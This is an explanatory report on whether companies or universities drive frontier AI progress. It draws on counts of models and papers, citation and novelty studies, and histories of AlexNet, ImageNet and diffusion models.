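# Whether Industry or Academia Drives Frontier AI Progress

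## What would it mean for industry or academia to drive AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast since the early 2010s, and both companies and universities have contributed. Researchers disagree about which deserves the credit. Some point to companies, which compete to sell cheaper or more useful systems. Others point to university research, especially work in which a mathematical or scientific theory suggested the method. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026), which compares papers and patents on language processing, cites scholars who credit academia with novel ideas and industry with refining them, and others who expect company researchers to advance new techniques. It describes the question of whether industry's research is less novel as unresolved.

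Industry in this dispute means companies, and academia means universities. Non-profit institutes and government laboratories fit neither word.

### The technical terms

Nearly every system discussed here is a neural network, a program with layers of simple connected units in which each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Doing this with many layers is called deep learning. Most leading models today use a network layout called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

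Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so fifty thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 4.3 × 10^26. This example is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the usual scale of training as tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same performance with less compute.

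Those weeks or months are pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers then adjust the model on narrower data, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. For most of the past decade, the gains came mainly from bigger training runs. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of them have come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer on each question. The question of who caused the "recent gains" therefore covers at least two sets of techniques, which may have different histories.

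A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most claims about progress rest on benchmark scores, although good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time across general tasks. A notable model is one that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has hand-picked for its dataset because of state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation. Developers can keep a model's weights private and sell access to it over the internet, or release open weights, which anyone can download, with or without the model's data and code.

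### The two claims

One argument that companies drive AI progress is that they can fund it. Developing a leading model from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies can raise that much because investors expect paying customers. A company loses business if its model is more expensive or less useful than a rival's, so its researchers look for whatever works, whether or not they can explain why, and learn from users whether it did. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people at frontier companies described a similar atmosphere of rapid work on capabilities under massive commercial incentives. Companies have also contributed ideas of their own. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), Liang, Zhuang and colleagues list the image-recognition network ResNet from Microsoft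 Research, the Transformer from Google and the GPT language models from OpenAI among industry's breakthroughs.

The case for universities starts decades earlier. Deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) came out of federally funded academic laboratories, according to *AI innovation*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Liang and colleagues write that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon when they formally introduced backpropagation, the procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. They add that Hinton and Salakhutdinov, at Toronto, found efficient ways to train deep networks. On this account, companies brought money and computers to ideas that university researchers had pursued before there was any commercial demand for them. The strongest version of the claim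 is that understanding came first, and researchers had good reason to expect the methods to work before anyone could afford to run them at scale.

### Where the claims come from

Economists and historians have debated this question about other technologies since the Second World War. The case for universities comes from Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and defined it as work "performed without thought of practical ends". He argued that it belonged in universities because preconceived goals and commercial necessity constrained industrial laboratories. Others turned his argument into the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then production.

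The claim that companies drive AI progress descends from the demand-pull model. According to the history *Pushes and Pulls*, people in several disciplines began to argue in the 1960s that market demand, rather than scientific discovery, stimulates innovation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviews eight of the main studies on both sides. Among those supporting demand-pull, Myers and Marquis found that the primary factor was a market factor in 45% of successful innovations, a manufacturing factor in 30% and a technical opportunity in 21%. Utterback found that demand was the motivating force in 60 to 80% of cases.

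These figures are less decisive than they look, because most of the studies began with innovations that had reached the market and worked backwards, and a product that sells will nearly always turn out to have met some need. Mowery and Rosenberg, in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, judged the findings "seriously flawed". Their main complaint was that the studies confused human wants, which are endless, with market demand. They asked instead for evidence that the demand facing a firm had shifted. Much the same complaint applies to AI. People have long wanted a machine that answers questions, so that want cannot explain why a good one appeared when it did. To credit competition with progress in AI, one has to show that something in the market changed, such as a rival's price, and that research changed in response.

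The answer also depends on how far back a study looks. Chidamber and Kon describe a study by Casey of high-fructose corn syrup, a great commercial success. The study covered 1932 to 1972 and traced the product to medical research on cell metabolism, unrelated to sweeteners. A study of only the last few years before launch would probably have found a food company responding to the price of sugar. Chidamber and Kon concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences in definition and research design. Likewise, an account of AI that begins with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 will favour companies more than one that begins with backpropagation in the 1980s.

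### Four senses of "drive"

The question is hard to answer partly because "drive" can mean different things. One meaning is to build the systems, which is the easiest to check. By this measure, companies lead. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that they produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, while Epoch AI found none from academia. However, this count shows only who built the finished models.

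Driving AI progress can also mean originating the ideas. Who did so depends on how far back one looks, whether one counts the bare concept or the first version that worked well, and which measure one uses. Liang and colleagues found industry teams ahead on citations and state-of-the-art models, and academic teams ahead on novelty, which the study measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. An unusual combination is some evidence of a new idea, but weak evidence that the idea later improved a frontier model.

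Industry and academia also supply different inputs to AI progress. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* names three inputs: data, computing power and skilled people. Universities train researchers whom companies later hire, and companies own most of the large machines. A typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four graphics chips (GPUs) at a time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. On four chips as fast as those in the example above, the fifty-thousand-chip run would take about 3,400 years, though the same academic may have taught the people who carry it out.

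Lastly, to drive progress can mean to steer it by deciding which problems get attention. Money and access to computing power both affect this. Liang and colleagues note that academics who lack computing power sometimes choose different problems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to evidence that industry's influence has already affected what researchers study in AI safety. Universities can also steer progress by releasing public datasets and benchmarks, which give everyone, including companies, a common target.

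One can consistently hold that companies build the systems, universities originated most of the ideas, both supply the inputs, and companies now do more of the steering. Two people who seem to disagree about who drives AI may each be right about a different one of these claims.

### The counterfactual test

A claim about causes is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The test is to imagine either industry or academia gone and everything else unchanged, then ask what would be missing today or how much later it would have come. Bush made such a claim when he wrote that industrial progress "would eventually stagnate" if basic research were long neglected. His claim is hard to refute because he didn't say when this would happen.

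The test is hard to apply to real cases. Chidamber and Kon quote Langrish and colleagues, who in 1972 gave one another the same facts about particular innovations, asked where each had originated, and got different answers. Langrish's group also remarked that manufacturing depends on electricity, so in some sense science lies behind every modern product. That is true but doesn't help assign credit, because nearly everything has a long list of things without which it could not exist. Credit should depend on how long an advance would have been delayed without the contributor, which depends on who else was close to it. If a second group would have found a method a year later, the first group sped up progress by about a year, however brilliant its work.

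The test gives opposite answers in two cases from physics. Thomas Edison, hurrying to develop a saleable electric light, heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed a curious effect, wrote it down and went on with his work. According to Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model*, Edison might have shared the credit for discovering the electron if he had followed it up. That credit went instead to J.J. Thomson, a professor at Cambridge. Irving Langmuir, by contrast, won a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces on electronic components. Nobody had seen such surfaces before General Electric and other firms began to make them, so without the industry he would have had nothing to explain. Research on the behaviour of very large language models similarly depends on somebody paying for the model first.

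The result of the test also depends on what is removed. Removing companies altogether would also remove their laboratories, machines and salaries. If only commercial pressure were removed, meaning the need to win or keep paying customers, a rich company might still fund research out of curiosity or for prestige. Evidence that companies mattered therefore does not establish that competition produced the recent gains, because that claim is about commercial pressure.

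### Place of work and motive

Where people work is separate from why they work, and every combination of the two occurs. The examples below come from older science, where motives are better documented than in AI.

| Place of work | Motive: a product | Motive: understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Thomas Edison at Menlo Park, in a rush to sell electric light | Irving Langmuir at General Electric, working out the physics of component surfaces |
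| University | Lord Kelvin at Glasgow, whose physics served industry and empire | Niels Bohr, looking for a model of the atom |

Langmuir and Kelvin don't quite fit their cells. Langmuir's work also gave General Electric patents that protected its market for years, and Kelvin also wanted to understand nature. Stokes, an American scholar of science policy, took such cases as proof that no single line runs from basic to applied research. He classified research by whether the researcher sought fundamental understanding and whether they aimed at a use. Bohr's work on the atom had only the first aim, and Edison's work on the lamp had only the second. Louis Pasteur had both, because he founded a branch of biology while trying to deal with anthrax in sheep, sick silkworms and spoiled wine. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research "Pasteur's quadrant."

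Much AI research is both basic and applied. Brookings describes a few companies erasing the old division of labour between basic work in universities and applied work in firms. The usual example is the Transformer, a research advance that went into products almost at once. A company affiliation on a paper is therefore poor evidence that the work was done under commercial pressure. It may have been corporate basic research, which a firm funds without setting a product or revenue target, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. A university affiliation is equally poor evidence that the work is theoretical. ImageNet, which helped start the deep learning boom, is a dataset of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and other academics put together.

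### What forecasters need from the answer

A forecaster would extrapolate different trends under each claim. If commercial spending produces the gains, the quantities to project are investment, chips and electricity, and the main risk is that customers or investors stop paying. If the gains depend on university ideas, research grants and the supply of trained people matter more, and the trend there is much flatter. The Atlantic Council puts US federal funding for AI research and development at around $3.3 billion a year, roughly level over four years. University research would also take a long time to affect products. In the studies that Chidamber and Kon reviewed, Utterback found a lag of eight to fifteen years between the information that prompted an innovation and its use. If AI kept to that interval, damage to university research in 2026 would reach products only in the mid-2030s or later,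 and a forecaster could not detect it in this year's models.

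## Who builds the leading models, and who writes the research?

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, while universities write most of the papers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

| Sector | Notable models, 2025 | AI papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 (91.6%) | 11.5% |
| Academia | 1 (1.1%) | 68.1% |
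| Industry and academia together | 5 (5.3%) | no separate category |
| Government | under "other" | 12.4% |
| Non-profit | under "other" | 4.6% |
| Other | 2 (2.1%) | 3.3% |

OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together built about 44% of the 95 models. A far larger group wrote the research, publishing about 258,000 English-language AI papers in computer science in 2024.

### How far to trust the model count

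Epoch AI picks notable models by hand, so Stanford HAI warns that the count is not a census. A model can qualify by setting a record, but records on general tasks now mostly require very large training runs, which favours companies. A small university model that tests a clever idea will usually have to qualify through citations, which take years to build up. The investment firm BOND (2025), whose slides reproduce an earlier edition of the count, notes that a zero for universities means only that Epoch AI has identified no notable university models. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so the academic figure for 2025 will probably rise.

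The number of university models would have to rise a great deal to matter. If Epoch AI eventually found ten from 2025 instead of one, and no more from companies, companies would still have built 87 of 104, or 84%. The citation lag is more likely to distort the trend. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), industry's share of models rises from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024. Part of that rise may reflect 2024 university models that other researchers had not yet had time to cite.

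### How companies took the lead in models

Academic laboratories produced around 65% of large-scale machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers 650 notable models and defines the large-scale ones as the top quarter by training compute among models of the same period. Company-only teams have dominated since 2017 and produced about 81% of large-scale models in 2022.

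Collaborations between academia and industry grew from a single-digit percentage of large-scale models in the early 2000s to about 20% from 2012 onwards. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these projects were partly a way for academics to move into companies, which would make them an early stage of the shift to industry.

The gap was widest among the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies built 16 alone and universities built one alone. The largest academic model of this general type, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

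Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reached a similar result in *Science* in 2023. *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, reports their finding that companies made the year's largest model, measured by number of weights, 96% of the time. Companies also produced 91% of the models that others use to measure progress, which the article calls leading benchmarks. Model size is a good measure of who had the money for computers, though not of who had the best ideas. The cost of computers is the most obvious explanation for the shift from academia to industry.

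Companies had taken over building large-scale models several years before ChatGPT created a mass market for chatbots at the end of 2022. Competition to sell chatbots therefore can't explain the initial shift to industry, though it may explain much of what companies did afterwards.

### How far to trust the paper count

The shares of papers are less reliable than the shares of models. A year earlier, Stanford HAI attributed 84.9% of 2023 papers to academia and 7.1% to industry. Academia's share of the world's papers is unlikely to have fallen by 17 percentage points in a single year. Between the two editions, the government share of Chinese papers rose from at most 7% to 25.1%, which suggests that a number of institutions were reclassified.

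Missing data may also have played a part. The sector shares exclude papers whose authors have no known affiliation, and such gaps have become common. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 papers, about twice the 2023 share. The two editions together show only that universities write roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of AI papers, which even at the lower end is several times what companies write.

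The lack of a category for joint papers hides more. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) separated joint papers in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and used a language model to classify the authors' institutions. They could not classify 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025, so they checked fifty of those by hand and assigned the rest to categories in the same proportions.

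On these adjusted figures, university-only teams wrote 64% of the preprints, joint teams 28% and company-only teams 9%. Companies took part in about 36% of the papers, roughly three times the figure of 11.5%. The sample of fifty is small, but the resulting margin of error for the university share is only about five percentage points either way.

The adjusted shares for 2021 were almost the same. The boom that followed ChatGPT more than tripled the number of preprints without much changing who wrote them. However, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the proportion of papers with company collaborators was rising in most of the five subfields it covered.

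Universities' lead in publishing extends to frontier topics such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers on these models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. Universities produced about 74% of the total, which also includes a small number of papers from hospitals and other organizations. Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university, but there are many more universities than companies.

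### The most-cited papers

Most papers have little influence, so the most-cited ones are a better guide to where important ideas appeared. Stanford HAI sorted each year's 100 most-cited AI papers by the authors' employers. The 2022 row adds up to 98 because two papers had authors with no known sector.

| Year of publication | Universities only | Companies only | Companies with universities | Other combinations |
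|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

The company-only figure fell steeply, to six in 2024, but it excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Counting those, companies contributed to at least 54 of the leading papers from 2022 and at least 32 from 2023. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, tying with Stanford for first place. At least one of those seven had outside co-authors, since companies wrote only six on their own.

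The ranking for the latest year will change as citations accumulate, but this lag probably doesn't explain a fall that was already visible in the papers of 2023. Stanford HAI's simpler explanation is that many company laboratories now publish less often or reveal fewer details. The most-cited papers of 2023 did include reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, but a report on a famous model can collect thousands of citations from people who only used the model, whether or not it explains how to build one.

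### Citations and novelty

Liang and colleagues compared companies and universities over a longer period, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications. They sorted the papers by whether the team was university-only, company-only or joint. Five years after publication, company-only papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than university-only papers to be among the most-cited 10% of their year.

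Company papers might get more citations only because they have large teams and well-known authors, both of which attract citations. To account for this, Liang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 149,303 papers, adjusting for team size, the authors' seniority and citation record, the year and the subfield. The adjustments narrowed the gap but did not close it. If their model uses natural logarithms, company-only papers had about 30% more citations than university-only papers before the adjustments and about 20% more afterwards.

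Joint teams of company and academic researchers had the most citations throughout, and their papers resembled those of whichever side led the project. Papers with company researchers as first and last authors were highly cited and conventional, while those with academics in both places were cited less and drew on more unusual sources.

*Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier study that also found that papers involving companies were cited more. That study used Microsoft Academic Graph too, so it is only partly independent. Neither result shows that the company papers were better, because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, people may cite a large company's paper because the company's name makes it seem reliable.

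The paper uses a list of 173 models from the 1950s to 2022, nearly 80% of them from the last decade. Around 2012, universities still produced most of the models with state-of-the-art results. In 2022, companies produced 25 and universities two. The paper describes the criteria for the list inconsistently. One passage requires every model to have at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance, state-of-the-art results and use in large projects, while another requires only one of the four. The looser version is more plausible, since the list appeared in 2022 and few models from that year could have gathered 1,000 citations by then.

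These figures are also not fully independent of the other model counts. Besiroglu, who was at Epoch AI, co-authored the list that Liang's team used, and the AI Index takes its models from Epoch. Much of the evidence that companies build the leading models therefore depends on one small group of researchers' judgement about which models matter, though the margins are so wide that a different group would probably reach the same conclusion.

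The case for universities depends more on novelty. To measure it, Liang and colleagues took every pair of journals or conferences in a paper's reference list and compared how often that pair occurred in the literature with how often it would occur if citations were random. This gives each pair a z-score, which is negative when the pair is rarer than chance would predict. Two language-processing conferences should score high because papers often cite them together, while a machine-learning conference and a radiology journal should score much lower. A paper's median score measures how conventional its sources are, and the lowest tenth of its scores measures its novelty.

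In 2020, the median novelty of university-only papers was 2.8 times that of company-only papers, and university-only papers still led after the same kind of adjustments as before. In the adjusted model, the gap between universities and companies was about 21 points, while the gap between robotics and language processing was about 46, so the subfield mattered roughly twice as much as the employer. Language processing, which produced the current frontier models, had the lowest novelty of the five subfields.

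One of the highly novel papers Liang and colleagues mention combines Bayesian statistics with neural networks to interpret chest X-rays. One of the highly cited papers they mention introduced Adam, now one of the most common procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training. The X-ray paper may be excellent, but Adam is more relevant to what made frontier models better.

A different measure of originality reverses the result. The disruption index is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on, suggesting that it replaced that work. Company-only papers scored 42% higher on this index than university-only papers. Whether academia is more original therefore depends on whether originality means combining distant sources or displacing earlier methods. Displacing earlier methods seems more relevant to frontier progress, although a company's fame could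 inflate that score as well.

Only 1,277 of 29,131 joint papers had a first or last author who worked for both a company and a university. Liang and colleagues counted those authors as academics, and got consistent results when they left the papers out. Career moves are harder to account for than dual affiliations, because most company researchers trained at universities and a count by current employer doesn't include that contribution.

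### Papers that companies paid for

Author affiliations also don't show when companies fund university research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for company funders in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

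The study's method has two large gaps. Its database lacked NeurIPS, the best-attended AI conference, so the study substituted another conference. Company employees also have little reason to thank their employer for a grant, so papers from a company's own laboratory can be counted as unfunded. This makes the study better evidence about company grants than about company research.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. The study's best-known figures are that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with no recorded funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each.

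Dividing the h-index by the number of papers favours small groups, because the h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers. There were 4,801 company-funded papers and 25,190 with other funding, so the comparison favoured companies. On the plain h-index, the papers with public or non-profit funding scored higher, with 893 against 570 for company-funded papers.

The medians are safer, and by that measure company-funded papers still get about twice the citations of other funded papers. But funding type is a weak predictor of any individual paper's citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Companies may also choose to fund researchers who were already successful, in which case the money did not cause the citations.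 Some company papers introduce widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and users cite the paper when they use the tool.

The findings on insularity are weaker. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers two percentage points more than the average across funding types. But the other two groups favoured their own papers even more strongly, which undercuts the "greater insularity" in the study's title. Liang and colleagues, who sorted papers by employer instead of funder, did find that company teams favoured one another's work more than academic teams did. Industry research may well be more insular, but the funding data are not good evidence of that.

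Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 for unfunded papers. This difference of about three months is very weak evidence that companies neglect older ideas. Papers with public or non-profit funding cited theoretical fields more heavily. That fits the view that universities do more theoretical work, but it does not show that the theory led to better models.

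### Why models and papers point in opposite directions

Companies and universities mostly produce what they have the resources and incentives to produce. Few universities have the computing power to build a frontier model, but a paper may need only a few people and a modest computer. Academics also need papers to get grants and promotions, while a company can sell access to a model without publishing anything about how it works.

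This also explains how company-only papers could fall from 19 of the 100 most cited in 2022 to six in 2024 while companies built a growing share of notable models. If companies had run short of good ideas, their models would probably have fallen behind those of other developers. They did not, so it is more likely that companies changed what they choose to publish. Gnewuch and Ruas see a similar move away from conferences and point out that Meta released its LLaMA report only as a preprint and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. A decline in publication is therefore weak evidence that companies are contributing less, and secrecy makes their contribution harder to measure.

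Some research papers exist because companies released models for others to study. Google released BERT, a language model with open weights, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying models in the BERT family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Most university groups could test or modify an existing model but could not train a comparable one from scratch. Universities could therefore write a large share of the papers on foundation models even if companies built most of the models in those papers.

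Industry also influences academic research, and the two have become harder to tell apart. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the methods, datasets and tools named in natural language processing papers from 2000 to 2022. University and company papers grew more alike, particularly after major technical changes, and academia became less dominant as a source of knowledge during those changes.

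None of these counts shows which papers a model's methods came from. If a company uses a method from one university paper in ten notable models, the totals rise by one paper for universities and ten models for companies.

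## Which breakthroughs came from universities, and did theory lead to them?

Tracing a method to its developers is a better way to find its origins than counting papers. Universities have a strong claim to the deep networks that recognise images, the diffusion models that generate them, and much of reinforcement learning. But companies contributed to all of these, and theory guided some of the work much more than the rest.

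### AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an annual competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Programs were scored mainly on top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right category was not among their five best guesses. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

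In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reached the 15.3% error rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a much larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's, which came from averaging several classifiers.

Most competitors used hand-designed features, such as statistical summaries of small patches of an image, and trained only the last stage of the program. AlexNet, a convolutional network, learned its features from the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and training turned many of them into detectors of edges or coloured blobs. Later layers responded to combinations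 of these edges and blobs. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the network needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every unit.

This design was more than twenty years old, and much of its development took place at a company. Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before moving in 1988 to Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research arm. There he trained convolutional networks to read handwriting, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, finds few differences in layout between those networks and AlexNet. The main difference was size. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights.

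Training a network that large required some newer techniques. Units in older networks usually passed their input through an S-shaped curve, which flattens at large values. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so learning slows down. AlexNet's units used the function max(0, *x*), which stays steep for all positive inputs. In a test on smaller images, a network with these units reached a 25% error rate on its training data six times faster than one with the older kind.

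Another danger was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. To reduce it, the team cropped and mirrored the photographs to make more examples. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training example, so that units can't depend on particular other units being present.

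Most of these choices came from experiment. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). The team chose several constants by testing them on held-out images, and lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled. They justified the number of layers by showing that removing one made the results worse. One step imitated the way active neurons in the brain suppress their neighbours, but the team kept it because it cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

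Theory still contributed to AlexNet. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, and the idea of stacked feature detectors came from neuroscience, but neither gave anyone reason to expect a win in 2012 rather than 1995 or 2025. Hinton's group had also spent years on unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns the structure of unlabelled data. AlexNet did not use this method, the most theoretical part of the group's programme, but it did use the max(0, *x*) unit, which came out of that research.

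### Who paid for AlexNet, and what companies supplied

AlexNet was cheap to train. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two Nvidia graphics cards that sold for about $500 each, and a training run took five or six days. The research behind it took decades and cost far more, and for most of that time few companies had a reason to fund it.

Much of the support came from Canada. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because of a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), he says in an article from the institute. CIFAR and Canada's science and engineering research council supported his work when neural networks were out of fashion, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). In 2004, CIFAR agreed to fund a programme that Hinton led for ten years, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among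 its early members. The programme's stated aims were to understand how the brain learns and to build machines that learn in similar ways.

CIFAR has an obvious interest in this story, and it takes donations from foundations, individuals and companies as well as governments. Still, a grant to study how the brain learns comes with little commercial pressure. Sandusky's account fits the usual argument for public research funding well, because the institute funded an unpopular idea for about 25 years before companies competed to buy it.

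The training data also came from a university. Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) had six authors, all at Princeton. Li then took the project to Stanford. She had noticed that image-recognition programs did better with larger and more varied datasets, so she set out to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly see. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words.

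Few colleagues saw the value of this. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a student, recalls in Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* that "prestige comes from building models". A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Li based her conviction on her experience with an earlier dataset of 9,000 images and on an estimate from vision science that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She had no theory of learning that predicted how many images a network would need.

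Companies made the project feasible. Li's team found candidate pictures with Google's image search and planned to pay Princeton undergraduates to check them, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images. ImageNet's listed sponsors are Google, Nvidia, Amazon's search subsidiary A9, the two universities and the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

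The NSF had supported the wider field for much longer. It says in *Decoding the Visual World* that it has spent more than $1 billion on computer vision since the late 1960s. That averages a little under $20 million a year, and much of it must have gone to the hand-designed methods that AlexNet replaced.

Nvidia contributed the GPU, which draws different parts of a game's scene at the same time. Training a neural network also consists of many small calculations that can run in parallel. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for programming its chips to do work other than graphics. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended it for scientific computing, not neural networks. When Hinton told Nvidia that he had just recommended its cards to a thousand researchers and asked for a free one, the company refused.

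Gamers' demand for better graphics gave AI researchers cheap parallel computing, so commercial pressure helped AI in that case. CUDA is a weaker example, because investors disliked the spending on it and the market for scientific computing was small. Huang was betting on customers who had not yet appeared.

Without the Toronto team, the breakthrough would probably have come a little later. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with a convolutional network trained on GPUs. Those contests used smaller datasets and did not persuade the rest of the field, but the Swiss group already had most of what the breakthrough required. Toronto's contribution was therefore less unusual, but the case for academia is no weaker, because the nearest rival was also an academic laboratory. ImageNet would have been harder to replace.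 The winners of its first two competitions used older methods and improved only slightly on earlier work, so few people had evidence that such a large dataset was worth building.

### The sale of DNNresearch

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed DNNresearch, a company with three people and no product. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it, and the offers reached $44 million before Hinton chose Google and ended the auction, according to *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Understanding AI gives $44 million as the price, but Segye Ilbo says the amount Google finally paid is not public, which is consistent with the University of Toronto's announcement, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013).

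The $44 million offer came to nearly $15 million for each of the company's three researchers. The company's main achievement, AlexNet, had run on $1,000 of hardware. Google acquired the rights to AlexNet's source code, but the team had already published the method and released its software for running convolutional networks on GPUs, so the bidders were mainly paying for the researchers' time.

The university's president, David Naylor, called Hinton's research "disruptive innovation with roots in basic research". Hinton kept a part-time post in Toronto. The university announced that Google had recently given his group $600,000. Hinton told AFP, in *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), that he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". The two students moved to Google, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. The sale shows why the counterfactual is hard to judge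 after 2013, because the same people continued the same research but a company now paid for it.

### How diffusion models generate images

Diffusion models are the best case for theory-led work. They generate pictures by learning to remove noise, which here means random changes to the pixels. To train one, a developer takes a real photograph and adds a small amount of noise, then a little more, and so on for perhaps a thousand steps, until nothing recognisable remains. There is no need to carry out every step, because a formula gives the result after any number of them:

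noisy image = √*a* × original + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* is the share of the image's variance that still comes from the original. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With a common thousand-step schedule, *a* is about 0.08 halfway through, so each pixel is 0.28 times its original value plus 0.96 times a random number. By the last step, the original contributes less than 1% of its starting strength.

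The network receives a noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise that was added. Since the developer added the noise, the right answer is known, and the training error is the average squared difference between the true and predicted noise. The network trains on millions of examples at every level of noise. It learns texture and fine detail from images with light noise, and the broad arrangement of a scene from images with heavy noise.

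To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise. The network predicts which part of the image is noise, and the program subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats. Shapes appear first and details later. Different starting noise gives a different picture. If the network has also learned from captions, a written description can guide each step.

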